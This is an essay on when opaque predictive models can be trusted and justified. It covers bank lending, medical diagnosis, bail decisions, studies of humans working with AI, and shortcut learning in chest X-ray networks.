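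An accurate prediction can also be the wrong basis for a decision. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. Organisations, however, often want to change what happens. Suppose a college uses a program to predict which students will drop out, so that it can offer them tutoring. One student has an 80% chance of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 78%, and another has a 40% chance, which tutoring would lower to 20%. If the college tutors whoever has the highest risk, it will choose the first student, although tutoring the second would reduce the risk of dropping out by ten times as much.

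When a decision can greatly affect someone's life, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want the organisation to show that the model's target serves goals everyone involved can accept, that the model is accurate in use, and that people have some way to change the result. They do not conclude that organisations should stop using predictions, and they ask less of systems that detect credit-card fraud, partly because American cardholders usually can't lose more than $50.

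Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further. They examined eight systems that predict people's futures, for purposes ranging from bail to life insurance, and found seven recurring flaws. One is that people may change their behaviour to get a better score. For example, a proposed American scheme for allocating kidney transplants would have favoured the patients likely to live longest afterwards. People whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. Wang and colleagues would treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids all seven flaws.

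It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers, since they have the data and the applicants don't. But many of the same flaws occur in rules that people write by hand. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing aid. The authorities rarely explained why. If they had used a model, they would have had to state what they wanted it to predict. A presumption against predictive systems is fair only if the method they would replace must meet the same standard.

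Anna's bank could justify its choice of target fairly well, because default is close to what a lender may reasonably care about. A hospital that uses medical spending to measure need has a much weaker case. The bank would have more trouble showing that Anna can challenge her result.

### Reasons that make a decision right

Even if the bank's whole scheme is defensible, Anna may ask whether it was right to refuse *her*. An answer would make the decision *justifiable*, meaning that there are reasons available to show why it is correct, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

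Sarid and Ben-Zvi wanted officials to disclose their motivating reasons. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the difference with a man who donates blood because he may have a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

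Babic and colleagues think people subject to a decision are owed normative reasons, meaning reasons that justify it. They compare this to an appeal, in which a judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to discover what actually motivated her. Similarly, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* remarks that nobody asks how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job. Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception to their comparison, which is that the appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

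In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine a system called "Justifiable AI" that would give normative reasons. An inscrutable model first recommends a treatment. A second program, based on a language model, then writes an argument for the recommendation, using medical knowledge and what the patient cares about. The argument doesn't have to match the first model's calculations. The idea comes partly from a program that explains why a photograph shows a western grebe by matching it to a description of the species, even if the classifier used other features to identify the bird.

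In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. The first model recommends palliative care, which aims to keep her comfortable rather than prolong her life. The second model's argument is that chemotherapy would give her only six more months and make them less comfortable. After her doctor checks the medical facts, Alice points out that six months is what she wants and chooses chemotherapy. The argument helps her because she can see from it why the advice is wrong for her.

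Defenders of justifiability also describe a case in which the model's advice is right. Chemotherapy might give a patient called Dave a few more years, but would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, favours it because most patients would accept that trade-off. But Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy meals with his community. The model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. If Dave and Susan learned only that the model had used his ethnic group, they might reject good advice as prejudice. Susan would see what she had overlooked if she were given an argument that mentioned food.

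Dave needs to hear about the food. It would still help Susan to know that his ethnicity affected the result, because the model might give the same advice to a man from the same community who hardly cares what he eats. She would then know to ask Dave about his own preferences instead of assuming them.

### Persuasive but false arguments

The second program will write an argument for every recommendation, including the bad ones. Defenders reply that bad recommendations should be uncommon, since the first model must be reliable anyway, and that people are better at finding mistakes in others' reasoning than in their own. They also say that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false fact or a faulty step that an expert could notice, but this isn't always true in medicine. "Most patients with these test results do better on this drug" may be true and a sensible reason to prescribe the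 drug, even if this patient turns out to be an exception.

Defenders also consider a choice between a program that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons and one that gives reasons but is right 80% of the time. They argue that a doctor should sometimes follow the less reliable program, if its reasons show that the other has made a mistake. Suppose both programs answer a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. The better program alone is right in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and the worse one alone is right in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. So when they disagree, the better program is about 25 times as likely to be right, and the worse program's reasons would have to be convincing enough to outweigh those odds.

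The doctor should switch only if the worse program's argument is more than 25 times as likely to convince her when its answer is right as when it is wrong. If arguments for right answers convince her 90% of the time, arguments for wrong ones must convince her less than 4% of the time. An argument that merely sounds sensible almost certainly can't meet that standard, but one that points out that the patient is allergic to the recommended drug can, because the doctor can check it.

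Reasonable arguments can also hide an unfair practice. A bank's program might refuse a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and give a required score of 720 as the reason, while requiring only 660 of similar white applicants. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Defenders recommend regular audits that compare the arguments across many cases. These could expose the double standard, but they depend on the bank keeping good records, and an applicant could not do one with only her own letter.

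Babic and colleagues would generally leave justifications to people. They would justify a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by considering how much he needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live, within moral limits such as never counting his race. They doubt that a program can decide which of these values should prevail. But people can also write misleading justifications.

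### When nobody knows the reasons

Muralidharan and colleagues want the doctor to check the second program's argument against established medical knowledge. If the first model has discovered something new, an argument that relies on the discovery may fail this check, while one that leaves it out may pass without giving the real reason for the advice. At Anna's bank, the second program might give the plausible reason that her debts are too high for her income, even though the bank lends to people with the same debts and income who use capital letters.

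In a related objection, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people don't need machine learning if they already know which considerations should decide a case. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by college grades and an entrance test, then use a model to find the best way to combine them. This reply works for inscrutable models that use sensible factors, but not for models that rely on nonintuitive patterns, where nobody knows why a factor should matter at all.

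A justification can still include an unexplained prediction as a premise. Suppose a model whose predictions have proved reliable in good tests predicts from photographs of Dave's retinas that chemotherapy would give him only a few extra weeks. His doctor can tell him that he would probably gain a few weeks and lose the pleasure of eating. Dave then understands why palliative care suits him, although neither of them knows which features of the photographs the prediction depends on. Muralidharan and colleagues could accept this justification, because they take the model's reliability about facts for granted. The doctor can't take it for granted, so she would need the test results. Records of how the developers chose their data and target would help her judge those results.

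Anna's bank can tell her that her risk is 28% and that it estimates loans above 25% do more harm than good. It can also explain why it chose to predict default and why it decided against using bank statements. She could dispute the threshold or the decision to save money on checks. But the bank acts on her prediction whether or not she accepts it, whereas Dave is free to ignore his. She most wants to dispute whether her typing is evidence of how she handles money, and the bank can answer that only with its test results.

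## Whether people should weigh a prediction against their own judgement

Suppose Dave's doctor, Susan, has examined him and expects chemotherapy to give him several more months, while the model's prediction from his retinas is a few weeks. In tests, the model has been right about such patients more often than doctors have. Susan could give Dave the model's answer, her own, or something in between. Adopting the model's answer because the model gave it, without judging the reasons for it, would be *deference*.

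*Preemptionism* is the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a version for AI before arguing against it. The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. If the model is right for 90% of patients and Susan for 80%, always adopting its answer will make her right 90% of the time. If she instead keeps her own answer for a quarter of her patients, and is no better than chance at picking the ones where the model is wrong, her accuracy drops to 87.5%.

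Lange prefers a *total evidence view*, on which Susan should add the prediction to the reasons she already has. An authority may not have considered everything Susan knows, and people may wrongly assume that such a successful system has. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her expertise, but an AI system often gives no such warning. And if Susan gives up her own reasons for an unexplained answer, she gets no other reasons to replace them.

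In practice, Lange would have Susan defer by default and hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because Susan adopts the answer when none of the four applies. Preemptionists could also accept the first two, since a system that is unreliable on some question is no authority on it. The views differ most over independent evidence, where Lange's rule requires Susan to reconsider but doesn't specify how far she should change her mind.

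### How much a prediction should change a doctor's mind

The imaginary disease test from earlier, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, shows how far. A sick person is 90/5 = 18 times as likely to test positive as a healthy one. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 18:

odds after the test = odds before the test × 18.

At a base rate of 1%, the odds of disease are 1 to 99 before the test and 18 to 99 after a positive result, a chance of about 15%. Suppose a doctor has felt a lump, and 10% of patients with such a lump have the disease. Her patient's odds start at 1 to 9, so a positive result raises them to 18 to 9, or about 67%. If she ignored the lump and used the usual figure for a positive result, she would put the chance at 15%. If an operation made sense above 33%, as in one of the earlier examples, she would wrongly advise against it.

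The calculation assumes that the test is as accurate for people with lumps as for people without them. That may be true of a blood test, but suppose that a calibrated model uses the patient's whole medical record, including the doctor's note about the lump, and gives the patient a 15% chance of disease. The lump multiplied the odds by 11, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, and the model's 15% already reflects this. If the doctor multiplies by 11 again, she will get about two-thirds when the right answer is 15%, and will recommend an operation that the patient shouldn't have, so she would do better to defer to the model.

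The doctor's evidence can also overlap partly with the model's. Perhaps the doctor never recorded the lump, but the model used the patient's three appointments in one month, and people with lumps tend to make more appointments. If, among patients with a score of 15%, lumps are three times as common in the sick as in the healthy, the doctor should multiply the odds by three, which raises the probability to about 35%.

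A list of a model's inputs doesn't always show what information the model has used. Suppose a model predicts the risk of heart disease from retinal photographs. A doctor might want to raise the predicted risk for a man, because men get heart disease younger and nobody entered the patient's sex. But neural networks can tell a patient's sex from such photographs, so the model may have already taken it into account.

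The doctor can find out whether the score already accounts for a patient's sex without understanding the network. The hospital can take past patients with the same score and compare the proportions of men and women who developed heart disease. If the proportions are equal, knowing a patient's sex adds no information beyond the score.

The total evidence view is therefore right in principle, since evidence the model has already used adds nothing. But someone who can't tell what the model has used may make fewer mistakes by following the preemptionist's simpler rule.

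### The case for practical judgement

Lange takes the four exceptions as a reason to keep people in charge, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a stronger case for human judgement. They argue that experienced people can notice what matters even when they weren't looking for it and couldn't have written a rule for it. Most of their examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, which many people think bears on whether to shoot him.

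The example is convincing, but the system correctly predicted that the man is an enemy soldier. It missed something relevant to the decision to attack, so the example doesn't show that people would be better at identifying soldiers.

Wood and Rebera recommend not using an opaque system by default. They describe judgement as a limited resource that runs down with tiredness, stress and too many decisions. A commander who can cope with the present attack, but not with a second front, should hand over some tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles, before she becomes overloaded. If she finishes the day with plenty of judgement left, she delegated too much. They hope limiting delegation will also keep people from losing their skills.

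This makes sense if the commander judges better than the system until she gets tired. If the system is better even when she is fresh, waiting until she tires only adds mistakes. Wood and Rebera partly allow for this by making an exception to their default when a system clearly improves outcomes. They also want users to get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. But a commander who uses a system only in emergencies will have little chance to learn those signs.

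In another of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. Human review works well here because the guard can check the answer directly. A loan officer can't check whether Anna will repay next year, so the officer's review is only another prediction.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared *clinical* prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms an opinion, with *statistical* prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts in the same way every time. He reviewed about 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did at least about as well as the experts. Later reviews reached similar conclusions, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites this work as extensive evidence that models predict better than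 people. Many of these formulas were very simple, so their advantage didn't depend on patterns beyond human understanding.

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to take into account and everybody understands how one would keep a man at home. But Meehl and others later warned that experts tend to find too many such exceptions and would do better to overrule formulas only rarely.

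Anna's injured hand looks like such an exception, but the loan officer can't tell whether it is one, because nobody knows why the typing pattern holds. Philosophers distinguish evidence against a conclusion from evidence against the grounds for it. Ten years of punctual rent payments would be evidence that Anna will repay, and the officer could use it without understanding the typing pattern, as long as it wasn't already factored into the prediction. The injured hand bears only on whether the pattern applies to her, and is not itself evidence that she will repay.

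### Judges and bail

Bail decisions are a good test of expert judgement, because a judge sees the defendant in person and has to predict what he will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on facts available to the judges, such as the current charge and past offences, to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider.

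Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues began with people the judges had released. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The model had predicted about 63%, so the judges may have picked out some of the safer ones, but they still released a very risky group.

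Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to test whether judges knew this but were reluctant to jail people. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If strict judges had ranked defendants by risk and only set a lower threshold for jail, those people should have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released.

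The stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If defendants had been jailed in order of predicted risk, an increase of only 6.3 points would have achieved the same reduction, and an increase of 13 points would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. This comparison starts with defendants whom lenient judges released and works out what would have happened if some of them had been jailed, so it requires no guesses about people who were never released.

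Replacing the judges' rankings completely would also release some people whom the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what these people would have done from the results for released defendants with similar records. On this estimate, using the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 41.8% without more missed dates. These figures would be too high if judges jailed people who were riskier than their records showed. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden differences. Still, the comparison of lenient and strict judges is better evidence because it relies less on estimates.

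Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the records. The model had none of the extra information that judges get from seeing a defendant. If that information were useful, the judges should have done better than the model, but they did much worse. On average, judges did more harm than good when they departed from their usual practice, whether they were responding to the defendant's appearance, their own mood or something else, though some of those departures may well have been right.

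### When people and models work together

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model, but they didn't study judges who could see its predictions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

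The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person worsened performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both:

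| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little idea when to overrule the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why people and AI together sometimes do better than either alone.

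The results give little reason to hope that human review will correct the best models, because people were worst at overruling models that were better than the experts. However, these results are averages, and outcomes differed greatly between experiments, most of which used the researchers' own tasks and materials. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared each combination of people and a model with whichever turned out to do better alone, while a hospital has to choose between doctors and a model before it knows which will do better.

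Experiments with newer AI systems have given similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only a small amount of their work.

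### A large gap in diagnosis

AI systems can now be much better at diagnosis than the doctors who would review them. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of one such system, MAI-DxO. The system had to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise its ideas as the results came in (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Older tests of AI systems often gave them all the facts at once or asked multiple-choice questions. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the project, that fixed case summaries don't capture how doctors reach a diagnosis.

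EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a separate study of emergency-room diagnoses, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

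The gap on the difficult cases is so large that a doctor needs a very good reason to overrule the system. If the two made their errors independently, only the doctor would be right in 0.36 × 0.17 = 6% of cases, and only the system in 0.83 × 0.64 = 53%. So when just one of them was right, it would be the system almost nine times out of ten. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, it would be the doctor even less often.

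However, the cases were simulated and the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would often send such a patient to a specialist. The study didn't include teams of specialists or doctors who could see the system's answer, and it didn't test whether patients would be better off.

### Whether explanations help people overrule a model

If people can't tell when a model is wrong, an explanation might help them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing trouble and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw AI predictions, some of them from a model that was deliberately biased, for instance to give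 anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which shaded the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at best the explanations prevented about seven points of the loss. This is a clear case of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite good reason to reject it. The shading could fall on parts of the X-ray unrelated to pneumonia, but most clinicians evidently didn't treat this as a warning.

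Accurate predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Across many experiments, the evidence is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance, compared with working alone, by more when it gave an explanation. But this would also happen if explanations merely persuaded people to follow a good system more often. To show that explanations help people overrule a model, an experiment has to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

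### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

People often can't explain their own judgements accurately, so it may seem unfair to demand explanations only from machines. *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay in Behavioral Scientist, imagines a society that has always used algorithms and is nervously considering a new technology, the human brain. It describes an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga on a patient who had undergone surgery to separate the brain's hemispheres. Gazzaniga showed a snowy scene to the right hemisphere and a chicken claw to the left, which usually controls speech. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

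Most people's brain hemispheres are connected, so the experiment doesn't show that their explanations are usually invented. The essay's evidence on consistency is more relevant to ordinary decisions. When pathologists judged the same biopsy twice, the correlation between the two judgements was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the essay's claim that algorithms are easier to understand is mostly about simple ones, and it says that neural networks are harder to interpret.

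Zerilli and colleagues would hold people and machines to the same standard, but Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human in two kinds of situation. They think this matters for technologies such as automated transport.

One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person is that the same mistake can affect everyone it is used on. A defendant may avoid a judge who distrusts men with tattoos by being assigned to another judge, but if a city uses a single model with a similar flaw, it will affect every defendant with the characteristics the model wrongly penalizes. This is mainly a reason to test the model more thoroughly, though, and a model is easier to test than a judge because an auditor can run it on thousands of cases and change one detail at a time.

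A hospital that won't use a model until someone has tested its accuracy should also require a test of how accurate doctors are when they overrule it. A doctor can usually give a reason for her decision, but that doesn't show the decision is accurate, since the bail judges could presumably have given reasons for theirs too.

### Finding out when overruling a model helps

The simplest test is to count how often people are right when they overrule a model. Suppose doctors overrule a model in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and are right in 20 of them. They have corrected 20 mistakes and introduced 30, so the hospital would have made 10 fewer mistakes by following the model every time.

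Counting mistakes is enough only if all mistakes are equally bad. In the earlier biopsy example, a 4.8% chance of cancer was enough to justify a biopsy. Suppose a doctor orders biopsies that the model advised against, and finds cancer in one patient out of ten. She is wrong nine times out of ten but is still doing more good than harm. If she cancels biopsies that the model recommended, she has to be right more than 95% of the time to do more good than harm. Hospitals should therefore count the two kinds of decision separately.

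A better test would assign cases at random to a model alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor who sees the model's answer and can overrule it. Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. That should show which is more accurate with real patients, but not whether doctors would improve on the system by reviewing its answers.

Courts can't easily run such an experiment, and they never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure how overrides affect accuracy despite these missing outcomes, and applied it to bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked which cases to overrule at random. The remaining 10%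 did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use than the other judges of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

So broken-leg exceptions do occur, but few judges are good at recognising them. A court could let only those judges overrule the algorithm, although it would have to check that they kept doing well on new cases, since a few of them may have been lucky.

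Anna's bank could test its loan officers' reasons in a similar way. Injured hands are too rare to study alone, but the bank could collect all the cases in which an officer thought there was an innocent explanation for the typing, lend to those applicants, and count how many defaulted. If about 28% did, as the model predicted, the officers' explanations would be no reason to overrule it. If only 14% did, the bank should let officers make these exceptions, even if nobody knows why the typing pattern holds.

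## Whether past accuracy shows that the next prediction is right

If Anna's bank lent last year to the applicants its officers vouched for, it might find that only 14% of them defaulted. To predict from this how next year's applicants will do, the bank has to assume that they will be similar to last year's. Any prediction based on a track record depends on an assumption like this.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases picked at random from the kind of patients a hospital will go on treating. Its true accuracy is then very probably between 88% and 92%. The record is much less informative about rare mistakes. If a certain mistake never occurs in *n* random cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A thousand cases without the mistake rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out a false-identification rate of one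 in a million would take about three million cases. The rare but serious errors that Durán discusses could therefore go undetected in almost any test.

A larger test would help with that problem, but it wouldn't correct for test cases that differ from the cases that matter, or for a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from both places combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

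A model could do better on the two groups together than on either one because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUC is based on comparing each sick patient with each healthy one, and in most of these pairs the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network that recognised the hospital could put those pairs in the right order without using the lungs. Ranking patients only by their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

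Networks trained to identify the hospital were right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

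Researchers can catch a shortcut like this without explaining the network. They can report results for each hospital separately, measure how accurate predictions based on the hospital's name alone would be, and test the network at a site that supplied none of its training data. These checks require knowing where the images came from.

Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one scanner's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. The problem can arise even with a single machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper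 on scanners that combine light and sound, warns that sensors change as they age. If a clinic scans its sick volunteers first and its healthy ones later, a model could learn to detect the sensor's age.

### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Testing at a new hospital catches only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way as several published systems. The COVID-19 images came from journal articles and websites, and the other images came from one American hospital, so the design had the same flaw as Wu and Zhang's study of faces. On images from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

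Some of the remaining half may also have come from shortcuts. In both sets of images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognised men would do fairly well on both sets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

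Chest drains are a clearer case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drainage tube into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A network that detects drains could do well at any hospital that uses them, but it would be finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it might miss a new patient who has no drain yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This comparison is easy to make, but only somebody who knows how doctors treat a collapsed lung would think to make it.

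Newer models also have this problem. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays and the reports that doctors wrote about them. Classifiers built on it detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without. The gap was small, but the classifiers' probabilities were badly calibrated, and some internal patterns looked like those that shortcuts produce. The evidence is weak because a check for shortcuts depends on accurate labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Three of the five images they inspected by eye contained a drain but were labeled as having none, and one supposed chest X-ray, labeled with lung diseases, was a picture of a skull.

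Looking inside a network can suggest what to check. DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image areas that mattered most to their network, and the maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these letters between images of patients with and without COVID-19 changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. The swaps are much better evidence that the network used the letters than the maps are. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that a network may contain information, such as which scanner was used, without relying on it. *Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on images with parts covered up, adds that a map can highlight the correct region of an eye photograph while the network relies on the wrong feature within it.

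DeGrave and colleagues think hospitals should demand explainable AI before they use such systems. Their own work supports the narrower conclusion that explanations are a good way to find possible faults in a system, but experiments are needed to confirm them.

A network may rely on misleading clues that nobody would think to check for. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that a team led by Hill trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans, and it was moderately accurate. Knees don't show what people eat, so the network had probably picked up signs of who the patients were or which clinic took the picture. The result is obviously suspicious because the question is absurd, but if the same clues had helped the network predict arthritis, people could easily have mistaken them for medical knowledge.

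### When conditions change

Even if a model uses no shortcuts, people can misjudge its predictions in a new setting. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 82% of positive results from the earlier imaginary test (90% sensitivity, 5% false-positive rate) would be right. If the government then offered the test to everybody, and 1% of them had the disease, only about 15% of positive results would be right. A doctor who relied on the clinic's record would badly overestimate what a positive result means.

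This error is easy to correct if someone knows the new base rate, and the results themselves give a clue to it. If *q* is the share of people who test positive, then *q* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*), which rearranges to

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the clinic, 22% of results are positive. If 5.85% are positive in the wider population, the base rate there is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%.

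The formula works only if the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate have stayed the same. The share of positive results would also fall from 22% to 5.85% if 20% of people were still ill but the test had begun to miss about nine out of ten of them. To tell whether the disease has become rarer or the test has become worse, someone has to find out whether a sample of people, including some who tested negative, really have the disease, but they still don't need to understand how the test works.

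Both kinds of change occurred in the pneumonia study. Zech and colleagues set the thresholds so that the networks caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. When the network trained at Mount Sinai flagged a patient, it was right 48% of the time at Mount Sinai but only 1.4% of the time at the NIH. The lower base rate alone would have reduced the figure to about 2%. It fell further because the network flagged 82% of the patients without pneumonia at the NIH, compared with 57% at Mount Sinai.

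*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia in children, warns that a model may still rank new patients well, and so have a good AUC, while its probabilities and thresholds no longer suit those patients. A hospital that adopts a model should therefore check the threshold on its own patients, even if the model has ranked patients well elsewhere.

Conditions can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a network for detecting COVID-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays taken up to February 2021, but 0.67 on another set from the same institution that ran until January 2022. The virus and its treatment changed over that period, but the two sets' dates overlap, and part of the gap may have come from how the researchers happened to divide their data.

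Anna's bank could suffer a more sudden change. If a popular phone started to capitalise names automatically, many people who used to type in lower case would look like everyone else, and the pattern would lose most of its value. Counting defaults would reveal this only after a year or so, when the loans had gone bad. The bank could find out much sooner by tracking the share of names typed in lower case, which would drop within weeks. But a bank that understood why the pattern held could have predicted the problem as soon as the phone came out. It would also know whether a change in typing habits made the old records worthless or only made lower-case names rarer.

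### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Some models pass tests of accuracy because the tests contain the same mistake as the model. American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

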